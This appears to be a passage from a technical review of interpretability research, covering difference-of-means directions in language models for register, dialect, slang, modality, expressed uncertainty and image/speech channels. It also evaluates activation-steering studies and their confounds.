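Seven pairs were enough to get a useful direction, but it's less clear what the directions represent. For the complexity of single words and phrases, word frequency alone works almost as well. Rarity can't explain formality in sentences, since the frequency baseline did worse than chance there. But static vectors, which contain no information about how a word is used in the sentence, reached 82.8% on formality. Context added only about 4 points, compared with 16 for complexity in sentences and 19 for figurativeness. So most of the success on formality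 could come from recognising formal and casual words one at a time.

The results by layer also suggest that the formality direction reflects word choice. For words and phrases, the best contextual results for formality came from the first layers or even from the input vectors, before the model combines any words. Lyu and colleagues say they study only word-level style and not, for example, syntactic structures.

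The test also has the same weakness as the business example. Both texts in a pair have roughly the same content, so a direction that is mostly about something other than register can still rank them correctly.

Contextual vectors tend to lie in a narrow cone, which makes even unrelated words look similar. Lyu and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling every dimension to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the 14 seed texts. Accuracy for complexity in words and phrases rose from 86.2% to 90.4%, but accuracy for formality in sentences fell from 86.7% to 79.9%. They also found that accuracy for formality was higher on longer texts (84% to 93%) than on very short ones (71% to 72%). Length may not be the reason, since most of the short and long texts came from different datasets. If it is, the result fits the idea that register depends on averages over many words.

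### A dialect direction from 7,000 pairs

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) uses the difference of means itself, with a much larger contrast set. It studies a dialect, which, unlike a register, is associated with a group of speakers. The researchers had Google's Gemini translate tweets from African American English into Standard American English. They split each sentence into a context and a continuation, recorded the activation at the last token of the context, and averaged the differences over 7,000 pairs. They did this for six models with 14 to 70 billion parameters.

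The models usually chose Standard English continuations, even after a context in African American English. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, chose the continuation in the same dialect for 39.3% of African American English contexts. Adding the direction at four layers raised this to 58.3% on held-out sentences. Across the six models, the gain was 18 to 24 points, and the share of same-dialect choices after Standard English contexts changed by less than 3 points.

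Translation keeps the topic fixed, which controls for the most obvious confound, but two others remain. People wrote the tweets and Gemini wrote the Standard versions, so the direction may partly represent the difference between people and Gemini. The pairs can also differ in formality as well as dialect, as "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room" do. The held-out continuations come from the same two sources, so a direction for casual human writing would also have improved the scores.

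The human ratings are better evidence because they don't depend on the Gemini translations. Three native speakers compared continuations for 200 contexts without knowing which came from the steered model. They judged the steered continuation the better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the unsteered one in 9.8%. It seems safe to conclude that the direction captures dialect, but how much else it captures is unknown.

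The researchers could check this with material they already have. Gemini also translated its Standard versions back into African American English, so computing the direction from the two Gemini versions would remove the difference in authorship. To separate dialect from casualness, they could score informal Standard English ("I'm gonna stay in my room") and see whether it falls on the African American English side or the Standard side. The paper's ablations vary the prompt wording, the layers and the steering strength, but they don't address these confounds.

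### Slang in three languages

In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) controlled for word choice by using the same target words in the slang and literal examples. Each word has both senses. For example, "fire" can describe a burning building or a great movie. The English data contain 2,835 uses of 130 words, the Hebrew data 4,527 uses of 18 words, and the Russian data 1,259 uses of 15 words. Some sentences already had labels, and GPT-4o-mini labelled the rest as slang or literal. In manual checks, at least 92% of the uses it labelled slang were slang.

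This study does not compute a difference-of-means direction. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection. The collection here has 131,072 directions, or features, and for any given token most of them are inactive. Kialy and colleagues ran the sentences through Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, took the activations for the target words at layers 9 and 20, and ranked every feature by

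Δ = share of slang tokens where it is active − share of literal tokens where it is active

The feature with the highest average Δ at layer 20 was active on 59.9% of the English slang tokens and 7.8% of the literal ones.

This ranking is related to the difference of means. If active features are coded as 1 and inactive ones as 0, Δ is the difference between the two group averages. But Δ doesn't reflect how strongly a feature is active, and the later steps discard nearly all the features and weight the rest equally. An ordinary difference of means on the same sentences might therefore point in quite a different direction.

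The researchers then looked for features in the top 100 for all three languages, and found 9 at layer 9 and 10 at layer 20. To see how many would overlap by chance, they shuffled the slang and literal labels within each language 10,000 times. The overlap then averaged 0.74 features and never exceeded 7. Shuffling the labels gives a much better comparison than picking features at random, which would give an expected overlap of about 0.00006, because some features are active on so many tokens that they often reach the top 100 whatever the labels are.

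The overlap is real but small. At layer 20, 210 of the 250 features in the three lists appeared for only one language. The shared features' directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.152, which is 7.8 times the typical size of their similarity with random features but still close to perpendicular.

For steering, Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of the ten shared features at layer 20, scaled the result to length 1, and added it with strengths from −150 (more formal) to 100 (more informal). The model completed 20 prompts in nine languages, and GPT-4o-mini rated the formality of each completion from 0 to 1. A negative correlation between strength and formality means that the steering worked as intended:

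| Language | Used to find the features? | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | −0.506 |
| Russian | Yes | −0.505 |
| Hebrew | Yes | −0.398 |
| Japanese | No | −0.508 |
| Thai | No | −0.499 |
| German | No | −0.458 |
| Amharic | No | −0.437 |
| Hindi | No | −0.425 |
| Georgian | No | −0.328 |

Across the six held-out languages, average formality fell from 0.548 at one end of the range to 0.245 at the other, with most of the change on the informal side. Five sets of ten random features, tried only in English and German, had almost no effect on formality.

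About 10% of the completions switched to another language, nearly always English, and this happened more often with informal steering. A switch to English slang would lower the formality score without showing anything about, say, Thai register. But switching can't fully explain the correlations, because more than 95% of the Japanese completions stayed in Japanese, and Japanese had the strongest correlation of all nine languages.

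The ratings are a bigger weakness. GPT-4o-mini's scores correlated with human ratings at 0.77 for English and 0.80 for German, but only at 0.47 for Hebrew and 0.37 for Russian. The other five languages, including Georgian and Amharic, had no human ratings, so their results depend on scores that were not checked.

### Do the controls support "language-agnostic register"?

Kialy and colleagues describe the shared features as a language-agnostic abstraction of informal register. The transfer to held-out languages is good evidence that the features are language-agnostic, since features specific to Hebrew or Russian words would be unlikely to make Japanese more casual. The features may still depend on English to some degree, as the researchers suggest that the shared part might be an English-anchored hub, given the direction of the language switches.

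The evidence that the features represent register is weaker. Using each word in both senses doesn't fully remove the effect of word identity, because the ranking pools all the words in a language. If one word makes up a larger share of the slang uses than of the literal ones, it enters Δ just as "business" entered the mean. This is a particular worry for Hebrew, where five words account for 78.5% of the slang uses. Computing Δ separately for each word and then averaging would fix this problem.

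Some of the metaphors also recur across languages. "Fire" is slang for something great in all three, and both the Hebrew and the Russian lists include the word for "bomb". Features for the figurative use of "fire" could therefore appear in all three top 100s without representing register in general.

A larger problem is that slang and literal uses of a word differ in meaning. The slang sense of "fire" or "sick" is an enthusiastic judgment, while the literal sense describes an event or an illness. The direction could therefore represent enthusiasm or opinion as much as informality. Comparing it with directions from shuffled labels doesn't rule this out, because shuffling removes this difference along with the others. Comparing it with random features doesn't either, because they wouldn't produce enthusiasm. Most of the steering prompts also invite an opinion, such as "In my opinion, the movie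 was". A model that became more enthusiastic would probably complete them with phrases like "so good", which a judge would rate as casual.

Kialy and colleagues acknowledge that the two uses can differ in meaning, topic, emotion and social stance. They argue that register can't be separated cleanly from meaning, and claim only a strong association with informal register. That limited claim is reasonable, and about half of the shared features favour recognisably informal tokens. But informality and enthusiasm can occur separately. "The performance was magnificent" is formal and enthusiastic, while "gonna grab some milk" is casual and expresses no judgment. If the shared features represent register, they should be more active on the second sentence than on the first.

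The researchers also steered each of the three languages with features that ranked in the top 20 for the other two but not for the language itself. At layer 20, the correlations were between −0.72 and −0.77, stronger than those for the features shared by all three. The ability to make text more casual therefore extends well beyond the ten shared features, and a direction that leaves them out may be more effective.

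## Do language models carry a direction for modality?

Modal status is easier to isolate than register because a researcher can make a probable event impossible by changing one noun, or sometimes by reordering the words, whereas a change of register usually affects many words at once. How certain a speaker sounds is a separate attribute, although words like "might" and "possible" make it easy to confuse with modal status. Channel is a third attribute, for which the evidence is good for images and captions but limited for speech and writing.

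### Modal difference vectors

Lepori and colleagues computed six directions, one for each pair of the four modal categories, and called them modal difference vectors. They took their contrast set from *Shades of Zero*, which has 70 items, each with one ending per category. In one item, a drink is chilled with ice, snow, fire or yesterday.

The researchers used full sentences and recorded the activation at the final full stop. This token is the same in every sentence, so it can't indicate the category by itself. They averaged the differences within pairs, which gives a difference of means.

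They chose the layer by five-fold cross-validation. At each layer, they computed the direction on four fifths of the items, tested it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every item had been used for testing. Then they recomputed the direction at the best layer from all the pairs. The test compares two sentences to see which lies further along the direction, so guessing is right half the time. This is easier than classifying a single sentence, because it doesn't require a threshold.

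The researchers then tried the directions on three other collections of sentences. One includes events that are impossible for reasons other than physics, such as staying awake for five years. The other two include sentences that are inconceivable because an object does something that only a living being can do, and both set traps for a model that relies on familiar word combinations:

- Semantic traps: the inconceivable sentence has the more fitting word. "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" is inconceivable, while the same sentence with "traveler" is merely improbable.
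- Lexical traps: both sentences have the same words, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher".

Lepori and colleagues compared their directions with three baselines. The first picks the sentence with the higher probability under the model. The second replaces the modal difference vector with a principal component of the model's activations on Wikipedia text, and the third replaces it with a random direction.

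In the five models with at least 2 billion parameters, the modal difference vectors matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories in the test collections, sometimes by a wide margin. They also beat the other two baselines. Sentence probability did well on the lexical traps but systematically ranked the wrong sentence higher in the semantic ones. The principal components did well only on the semantic traps. The modal difference vectors did well on both, so they must reflect more than the probability the model assigns to the words.

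The directions were less accurate in the six smaller models, where sentence probability was better at telling probable events from inconceivable ones. The amount of training text, as well as model size, may explain why the results change at about 2 billion parameters. Four of the six smaller models belong to the GPT-2 family from 2019, which was trained on far less text than newer models.

The distinctions emerge in the same order with increasing model size, training time and layer depth. Inconceivable events separate from the rest first, followed by probable from impossible, probable from improbable, and finally improbable from impossible. *Shades of Zero* reports that the probabilities OLMo-7B assigns to the same events separate in a similar order during training, with improbable and impossible again separating late. Young children also struggle to tell improbable events from impossible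 ones.

Lepori and colleagues also used the directions to predict how people categorise events. They projected each sentence onto three of the directions and fitted a logistic regression to the share of people who chose each category, always predicting sentences they had left out of the fit. These predictions were closer to people's answers than predictions from any of the baselines. Their examples from Gemma-2-9B show the difference from sentence probability:

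| "Someone is about to…" | People who said "possible" | Predicted from the directions | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

Sentence probability is at a disadvantage because it provides one number per sentence and the directions provide three, but the principal components and random directions also provide three and did worse too. When people chose among four categories, the regression needed all three directions. When they judged only whether an event was possible or whether a sentence was nonsense, dropping any one direction made no significant difference.

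### Possibility, or something that accompanies it?

A direction that separates possible from impossible events might represent likelihood instead, or how easy an event is to picture. The human data in *Shades of Zero* help to distinguish these. In one experiment, 149 people sorted the events into the four categories, and in another, 50 people rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100:

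| Category | "Baking a cake inside…" | People who chose this category | Mean likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

Lepori and colleagues found that the direction between probable and improbable events correlates strongly with rated likelihood. Improbable events are by definition unlikely, so the correlation isn't a confound.

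The direction between improbable and impossible events is the most relevant to possibility and the hardest to interpret. It correlates with likelihood, how easy a sentence is to picture, how much sense it makes and how grammatical it is. It could plausibly represent likelihood instead of possibility, since the average likelihood ratings of the two categories are 40 points apart. A stricter contrast set would compare impossible events with possible ones that people also rate close to zero, such as winning the lottery five weeks in a row.

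Likelihood ratings for impossible and inconceivable events are statistically indistinguishable, so likelihood can't explain the direction between them. This direction correlates selectively with how easy a sentence is to picture and how much it makes people think of physical objects and places. Lepori and colleagues suggest that imagination may separate the two categories.

A simpler explanation is that the direction separates concrete nouns from abstract ones. In the contrast set, the inconceivable endings are abstract or non-physical (a sigh, yesterday, applause, a number), while the impossible ones in the published examples are visible things (a freezer, fire, a rainbow, a leaf). A direction from concrete to abstract nouns would produce the same correlations. It would also explain why models separate inconceivable events first, since it's easier to tell that a noun is abstract than that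 an event couldn't happen. None of the three test collections contains both impossible and inconceivable events, so they don't test this direction.

The direction between probable and inconceivable events has better support. It ranks "The teacher bought the laptop" above "The laptop bought the teacher", which would not be expected of a direction that tracked only abstract nouns.

The directions might all simply reflect the model's output probabilities. In *Shades of Zero*, five models with 124 million to 70 billion parameters gave probable endings the highest average probability, followed by improbable, impossible and inconceivable ones. A baseline that counts word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four categories, so the models' success doesn't come from simple co-occurrence. Sentence probability is therefore a confound in the contrast set that Lepori and colleagues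 used, and the semantic traps are the main evidence that the directions contain something other than probability.

Output probabilities also differ from possibility in ways that matter outside such simple sentences. They vary widely among impossible and inconceivable events, nearly all of which people rate close to zero. Fiction and metaphor also affect them. *Shades of Zero* gives the example of a wizard who plucks a scale from his fire-breathing pet, where "dragon" is a very likely word even though dragons don't exist.

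Lepori and colleagues also report a preliminary steering experiment. They had Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B complete 30 sentence openings while adding a direction that leads from probable events to improbable, impossible or inconceivable ones, and measured the surprisal of the completions under the unsteered model. Surprisal generally rose in the expected order: no steering, improbable, impossible, inconceivable.

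This is weak evidence about possibility. Almost any disturbance that makes a model write oddly will raise surprise, and the experiment didn't compare against random directions. The completions are mixed. For "Someone measured the furniture using a", steering toward "impossible" gave "telescope" and "microscope", which are instruments, but wrong for the task. For "Someone treated the wound using a", it gave "Japanese", "French" and "real-life", which aren't instruments.

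Steering toward inconceivable events often produced words like "smile", "mind", "number" and "team". But "Someone fed the child with a smile" and "Someone fixed the car with a team" describe ordinary events. If the direction represented inconceivability, the steered model should avoid these completions. They make more sense if the direction largely promotes nouns that don't name a physical tool.

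### Expressed certainty

Modal status describes whether an event is possible, regardless of how certain the wording sounds. "The drink might be in the fridge" hedges about an ordinary situation, while "He certainly chilled it with fire" confidently describes an impossible one. The word "possible" can express either uncertainty or modal status. People use it as a hedge for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%, according to studies cited in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025). As a modal status, it also covers things that happen every day.

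*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of expressed certainty as a difference-of-means direction. The researchers asked three chat models factual questions from three collections, using a prompt that elicits uncertainty. A larger model scored how much doubt each answer expressed, so that "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" would score higher than "Bournemouth". For each collection, the researchers computed the difference in mean activations between the questions with the most doubtful answers and those with the least doubtful. They recorded the activations at the last token of the question, before the model had written any of its answer, so the direction reflects how doubtful the answer will be.

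From the middle layers onwards, the directions from the three collections were very similar. In all three models, adding the direction made answers more doubtful and subtracting it made them less doubtful. The direction from one collection, TriviaQA, also worked on the other two.

A model can sound certain when it is uncertain. To measure the model's uncertainty, Ji and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated how widely the answers spread over the groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between this measure and expressed doubt was 0.59 on TriviaQA, 0.38 on NQ-Open and only 0.05 on PopQA. The model often answered without hedging even when its other answers to the same question had different meanings.

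The researchers then steered the model towards doubt whenever its answers varied more than its wording suggested. For comparison, they did the same with random vectors. The table gives the percentage of answers that were wrong but sounded confident:

| Questions | No steering | Random vectors | Uncertainty direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 23.3 | 20.1 | 19.0 |
| NQ-Open | 40.2 | 35.2 | 26.2 |
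| PopQA | 33.7 | 28.8 | 21.6 |

The uncertainty direction clearly outperformed random vectors on two of the collections, but on TriviaQA the difference was only about one point. Much of the improvement came from refusals. Averaged over the three collections, confident wrong answers fell by 10.1 points, but wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7, so hedged wrong answers rose by only 3.4 points. Refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% of responses, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. The direction may therefore represent refusing to answer at least as much as answering cautiously.

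The contrast set has a confound too. Questions that get doubtful answers are usually harder and more often about obscure people and places. A direction for obscurity would transfer between the three collections just as well, because obscure questions cause doubt in all of them. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) probably has the same problem, since it subtracts the mean over the 25 trials with the lowest stated confidence from the mean over the 25 with the highest.

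*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a better design because it computes each difference within a single question, which keeps the topic, difficulty and prompt framing the same on both sides. The difference is then the part of the activation that changes with the confidence the model states.

Another way to control for difficulty is to change one premise of a puzzle. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, told Qwen3-4B that a pencil is in one of three boxes. If the puzzle rules out two boxes, the pencil *is* in the third, but if it rules out only one, the pencil *might* be in that box. The model wrongly sounded certain in 14% of the uncertain cases.

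They looked for transcoder features rather than computing a difference of means. Transcoder features resemble sparse autoencoder features but come from a network that approximates what one part of a layer computes. Suppressing the 20 strongest uncertainty features reduced correct expressions of uncertainty from 99% to 0%, whereas suppressing the 20 strongest certainty features left the model just as certain. In this model, certainty seems to be the default, and a few features override it. A single direction could still describe this, but it would run from no uncertainty to high uncertainty rather than between two opposites.

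Mazzaccara and colleagues then strengthened the uncertainty features while the model answered questions about probable and improbable events taken from Lepori and colleagues. When asked whether someone could start a fire using kindling, the model answered "could start a fire" instead of "can start a fire". The event is as probable as before, so the steering changed the wording but not the event's modal status.

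But the two attributes weren't completely independent. Steering made answers about probable events only slightly less certain, and stronger steering had no further effect. Answers about improbable events kept getting less certain as the steering grew stronger. None of these studies runs a direct test, which would involve computing a modal difference vector and an uncertainty direction in the same model, using sentences that combine each modal status with both confident and hedged wording.

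### Images and text

Models with separate encoders for images and captions show the clearest channel direction. Researchers call the distance between the average image vector and the average caption vector the modality gap, and the difference behind it is exactly a difference of means:

g = μ_image − μ_text

In the models Sharma and Saxena studied, g lies almost entirely along v, the main axis of variation. On held-out data, v separated images from captions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0, while random directions averaged 0.5.

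The direction is easy to find, but it's unclear how much of it concerns the medium. In *Process then Retrieve*, Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues (2026) summarise earlier findings that the gap exists in randomly initialised models and persists through training partly because images contain more detail than their captions. So g may combine effects of initialisation, content and medium. In *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026), the gap mostly shrank as the encoders grew, apart from a small increase at the largest sizes, but the size of the gap didn't explain how well the models classified images.

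One might expect that removing a channel direction would leave the content alone. Sharma and Saxena show why this fails when a model classifies an image by comparing it with a caption for each class. Let x be the image vector, t the caption vector for a class, and b the average position of images along v. Subtracting the average offset from the image changes the score to

(x − bv) · t = x · t − b(v · t)

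The last term depends on the class. Suppose b is 0.5, "cat" scores 0.30 and "dog" scores 0.29, and their captions lie at −0.10 and −0.14 along v. After the subtraction, "cat" scores 0.35 and "dog" scores 0.36. The answer changes from "cat" to "dog" even though the subtraction was the same for every image.

In the experiments, this subtraction changed 27% of the predictions. Many of the changes cancelled out, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 58.7%. The same kind of subtraction helped when a search returned images and texts together, because v had caused results to be ranked by channel before content. Subtracting each channel's complete mean, which removes all of g, not just the part along v, improved both classification and mixed search, but slightly reduced accuracy in ordinary searches that used one channel to find items in the other.

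Language models that accept images usually receive them as a series of vectors from a separate image encoder, placed before the text tokens in the residual stream. *MaLoRA* (2025) defines a gap for each layer of such a model as the distance between the mean attention keys of image and text tokens. This distance doesn't establish that the model uses the direction between the two means.

Shanbhag and colleagues give a reason to expect the direction to change between layers. In PaliGemma, a small model of this type, the image vectors barely changed through the first ten layers, while the text vectors changed sharply at one of them. An encoder has already processed the image vectors, whereas the text vectors start as individual word pieces. An image-minus-text direction from an early layer would therefore also contain the difference between processed and unprocessed input.

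They also found that replacing the late activations of image tokens with early ones hardly changed the model's output, while doing the same for text tokens changed it enormously. This comparison is less informative than it looks, because the model predicts its next word from a text position, so overwriting the late text activations destroys the prediction directly.

An attribute may also have different directions in text and in images. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, applied the method of Sofroniew and colleagues to stories and to pictures, mostly of faces, in three models. For the same emotion in the same model, the text and image vectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.15 to 0.31. This is well above what unrelated vectors would have in a space of thousands of dimensions, but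 still low.

Nevertheless, when the researchers added the vectors to the image tokens of a photograph, the text vectors shifted the model's reading of the facial expression about as selectively as the image vectors did. The low similarity may also be due more to the materials than to the medium, since stories and portraits differ in many other ways. Even two sets of face photographs led to noticeably different relations among the six emotions. Nobody seems to have made this kind of comparison for register, for instance between a formality direction from typed letters and one from photographs of the same letters.

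*Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) computes a direction for whether a model relies on the image or the text when the two contradict each other in a question. It subtracts the mean activation when the model follows the image from the mean when it follows the text. Both channels are present on both sides of the subtraction, so the result isn't a channel direction. Steering along it reduced reliance on misleading images from 42.3% to 30.2%. When the image and text appeared in the other order, the same intervention could strengthen an existing preference for text.

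### Speech and writing

The available results on speech show how similar spoken and written inputs become inside a model, but provide little evidence about a single direction between them. In *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026), activations for spoken input mapped mostly to speech tokens in the first few layers, to text tokens through most of the middle layers, and back to speech tokens at the end. *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence* (2026) likewise found that speech and text match best across a broad band of middle layers. A speech-minus-text direction would probably depend heavily on the layer, and one from an early layer might be useless in the middle layers.

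Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Modality Gap*, found that speech and text vectors point in increasingly similar directions in deeper layers, while the distance between them grows. This would complicate a difference of means. Suppose the mean speech vector points the same way as the mean text vector but is 20% longer. Then

μ_speech − μ_text = 1.2μ_text − μ_text = 0.2μ_text

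and the "speech direction" is simply the direction that speech and text have in common. Scaling every activation to the same length before averaging would avoid this.

The evidence is thinnest for spoken style in written text, such as transcripts. *HANSEN* (2023) compared texts that language models wrote in spoken and written styles with human examples of both. On a set of stylistic features, human speech was closer to the models' spoken texts than to their written ones, and human writing was closer to their written texts. The check was small, with 100 samples of each kind, and it measured the texts, not the models' activations. It suggests that the models distinguish the two styles, but they could do so without representing the difference as a single direction.

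Nobody appears to have published a difference-of-means direction for spoken versus written style. Computing one would be easy, but comparing transcripts with articles would also capture differences in topic and sentence length, as well as the "um"s and false starts of speech. A better contrast set would pair spoken and written explanations of the same things by the same people, with the hesitations removed from the transcripts.

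## Does adding a style direction change how the model writes?

Adding a style direction usually changes the writing, but only within a limited range of strengths. A weak addition leaves the text looking the same, and a strong one makes it repetitive or meaningless. Even within the useful range, a written instruction often works better.

### The formula and its settings

Steering adds a multiple of the direction v to an activation h while the model generates text:

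h′ = h + αv

The researcher has to choose the layer, the token positions, the strength α and its sign.

*Causal-Steer* (Wang, Yao and Chen, 2026) tested blocks of consecutive layers in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to find the best ones to steer. Steering layers 18 to 23 had the strongest effect on style, while steering only the first ten layers had far less effect and sometimes damaged the output.

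The simplest choice is to add v at every token the model generates. Some researchers add it only at the first token, or reduce its strength as the text goes on.

The value of α means little by itself, because the effect also depends on the lengths of v and h. A more informative number is the length of the addition relative to the length of the activation:

r = |α| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

If activations typically have length 100 and v has length 20, then α = 1 gives r = 0.2. If the researcher first scales v to length 1, the same change needs α = 20, so published strengths are hard to compare. Wang and colleagues scale their vectors to length 1 and use strengths up to 40, while researchers who keep the original length often use strengths around 1.

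Steering at many layers needs a smaller α at each, because the residual stream carries every addition forward to all later layers.

The sign of α determines which way the style moves. For example, if v is the formal mean minus the casual mean, adding αv should make the text more formal when α is positive and more casual when α is negative.

### Why weak steering is invisible and strong steering breaks the text

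Suppose a model is about to greet someone and chooses between "Hello", "hey" and "lol", which have scores of 5, 3 and −3. Suppose also that each unit of casual steering adds 1 to the score of "hey" and 2 to that of "lol". The probabilities are then:

| Steering strength | "Hello" | "hey" | "lol" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12% | 0.03% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 26% | 71% | 4% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 12% | 88% |

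At strength 1, "Hello" is still the most likely token. A model that always picks the top token would write the same text as it would without steering, and one that samples from the probabilities would change only some of its greetings. At strength 3, the steering works as intended. At strength 8, "lol" is the most likely token, and it would be in most other positions too, because the steering raises its score whether or not it fits the sentence.

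In real models, the later layers don't respond to v in proportion to its size, but this kind of repetition still occurs. Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024) steered a model towards sadness in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* and got a character description that degenerated into "sadly sadly sadly".

Strong steering also weakens the rest of the activation, because layers in current transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before they read it. If v is perpendicular to h, steering shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + r²) of its usual size, which is 98% for r = 0.2, 71% for r = 1 and 32% for r = 3. That content includes the topic, the grammar of the unfinished sentence and the user's question, so these influence the output less as r grows. Errors then accumulate, because each new token depends on the ones the model has already written.

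Increasing α also amplifies any confound in v. Konen and colleagues, for example, computed a direction for positive sentiment from restaurant reviews and asked the steered model about a typical family's day in 1980. The answer was cheerful but mostly described a delicious breakfast, a home-made lunch and a varied dinner.

### Early style vectors and a test with readers

Konen and colleagues used Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. For each style, they took the mean activation on text in that style, subtracted the mean activation on all other styles in the collection, and added the result to the model's activations at layers 18 to 20. They tested this method on 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa, and 49 open-ended prompts, such as a request to describe a piece of artwork.

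Steering towards a sentiment or an emotion clearly changed the answers to the open questions but had almost no effect on the factual ones, which is unsurprising because a short factual answer leaves little room for style. For comparison, the researchers also gave the model, Alpaca, written instructions such as to answer "in a positive manner". These barely changed the sentiment, although similar instructions for emotions worked better. Alpaca was much worse at following instructions than current models are, so the comparison provides little evidence about how well prompting works today.

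The researchers also computed a direction from 18,395 Shakespearean sentences and their modern versions. This contrast is closer to register, and the pairs control for topic. When asked to define happiness, the steered model described a state "wherein the soul is freed from the bondage of sorrow". The researchers give example answers for this style but don't report how often the steering worked. They used a strength of 1.6 for the Shakespearean answer and 0.8 for the modern one, and they attribute the difference to modern English being closer to the model's usual style.

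Members of the same group later tested whether readers notice the change. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) steered a version of Llama 3 8B towards six emotions, using 19 prompts and eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Ten people read all the texts for each prompt and rated, from 0 to 7, how strongly each text expressed each emotion and how comprehensible it was. In total, 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings.

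| Target emotion | Average rating without steering | Average rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

Readers noticed the steering for every emotion except surprise. For most emotions, the text stayed about as comprehensible as unsteered text up to a strength of 0.15 to 0.2 and then became less so, which means the highest ratings in the table come from text that was already harder to understand. The rating for joy peaked at 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell.

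These strengths are much lower at each layer than those of Konen and colleagues, but Diallo and colleagues steered every layer. If the vectors were the same at every layer, a strength of 0.15 at 32 layers would add 4.8 copies of the vector in total, compared with 3 copies for a strength of 1 at three layers.

Despite its title, this study covers only emotional tones. It is good evidence that readers can notice the effect of adding a difference-of-means direction, and that there is a useful range of strengths. But formality rarely shows in single words, so the change might have to be stronger for readers to notice it.

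### Steering formality

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steered the formality of Mistral 7B, another small chat model. They wrote 30 pairs of prompts, each with four example answers that were formal in one version and informal in the other. They recorded the outputs of the attention heads, which are the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, and averaged the differences between the two versions. They did this separately for each token position in the generated answer, so each position had its own direction.

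They then compared several ways of setting the strength over the course of an answer:

- Steering only the first token worked for formal answers but not for informal ones. The model writes formally by default, so the formal result is not much of an achievement.
- A constant strength worked in both directions, and a strength of −1 along the formal direction made the answers less formal than the model's usual style. But even weak steering led to a large increase in perplexity, a measure of how improbable a model finds a text.
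- A strength that fell steadily to zero kept most of the effect and disrupted the text less, though still considerably at high strengths.

These results suggested that the model needs less steering once it has started writing in the right style. Scalena and colleagues therefore set the strength anew at each token. They compute the model's probabilities for the next token without steering (p) and with strong steering (q), keep only the likeliest tokens, and use

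α = min(KL(p ‖ q), 2)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose an informal answer is about to begin, and the two leading candidates have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 without steering but 0.2 and 0.8 with it. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15, so the steering is fairly strong. Later, when the text is already informal, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.2 without steering and 0.85 and 0.15 with it. The divergence is then about 0.01, and the steering practically switches off.

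The steering strength generally fell sharply after the first few tokens. This method gave the best overall balance between style and fluency when the researchers steered towards informality and another language together.

Wang and colleagues try to keep content out of the direction. They fine-tune the model on formal text by training a small addition to its weights, then run the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and take the difference between their activations. Because both models read the same content, this difference should be the effect of the formal training. They do the same with informal text, reverse the sign of that result, remove some noise and combine the two.

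To test this, they steered answers to everyday questions and had GPT-4.1 rate the formality and fluency of the results from 1 to 10. When steering towards formal text, the difference of means scored 6.83 for formality and 6.25 for fluency, while their trained direction scored 8.61 and 8.66. When steering towards informal text, the two methods were almost equal. The difference of means scored 2.30 for formality and 8.08 for fluency, compared with 2.22 and 7.73 for their direction. The difference of means is therefore a reasonable way to make text casual, and the extra training mainly helps with formal text.

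The comparison includes neither the unsteered model nor a plain instruction to write formally, so it's unclear how much each method changed the text or whether any of them worked better than the instruction would have.

In a related test, the same researchers steered how advanced an explanation is and compared directions from the last token with directions averaged over all tokens. With last-token directions, answers steered towards "complex" and "simple" had difficulty ratings of 5.37 and 4.18, a gap of about 1.2 points. With averaged directions, the ratings were 8.00 and 2.85, a gap of more than 5. This supports the idea that averaging suits attributes spread over a whole text, though the test covered only one attribute.

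Steering towards more advanced explanations also made the answers more formal, and steering towards formality made them more advanced. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a natural link between advanced content and formal language. The cause could equally be that each direction contains some of the other attribute.

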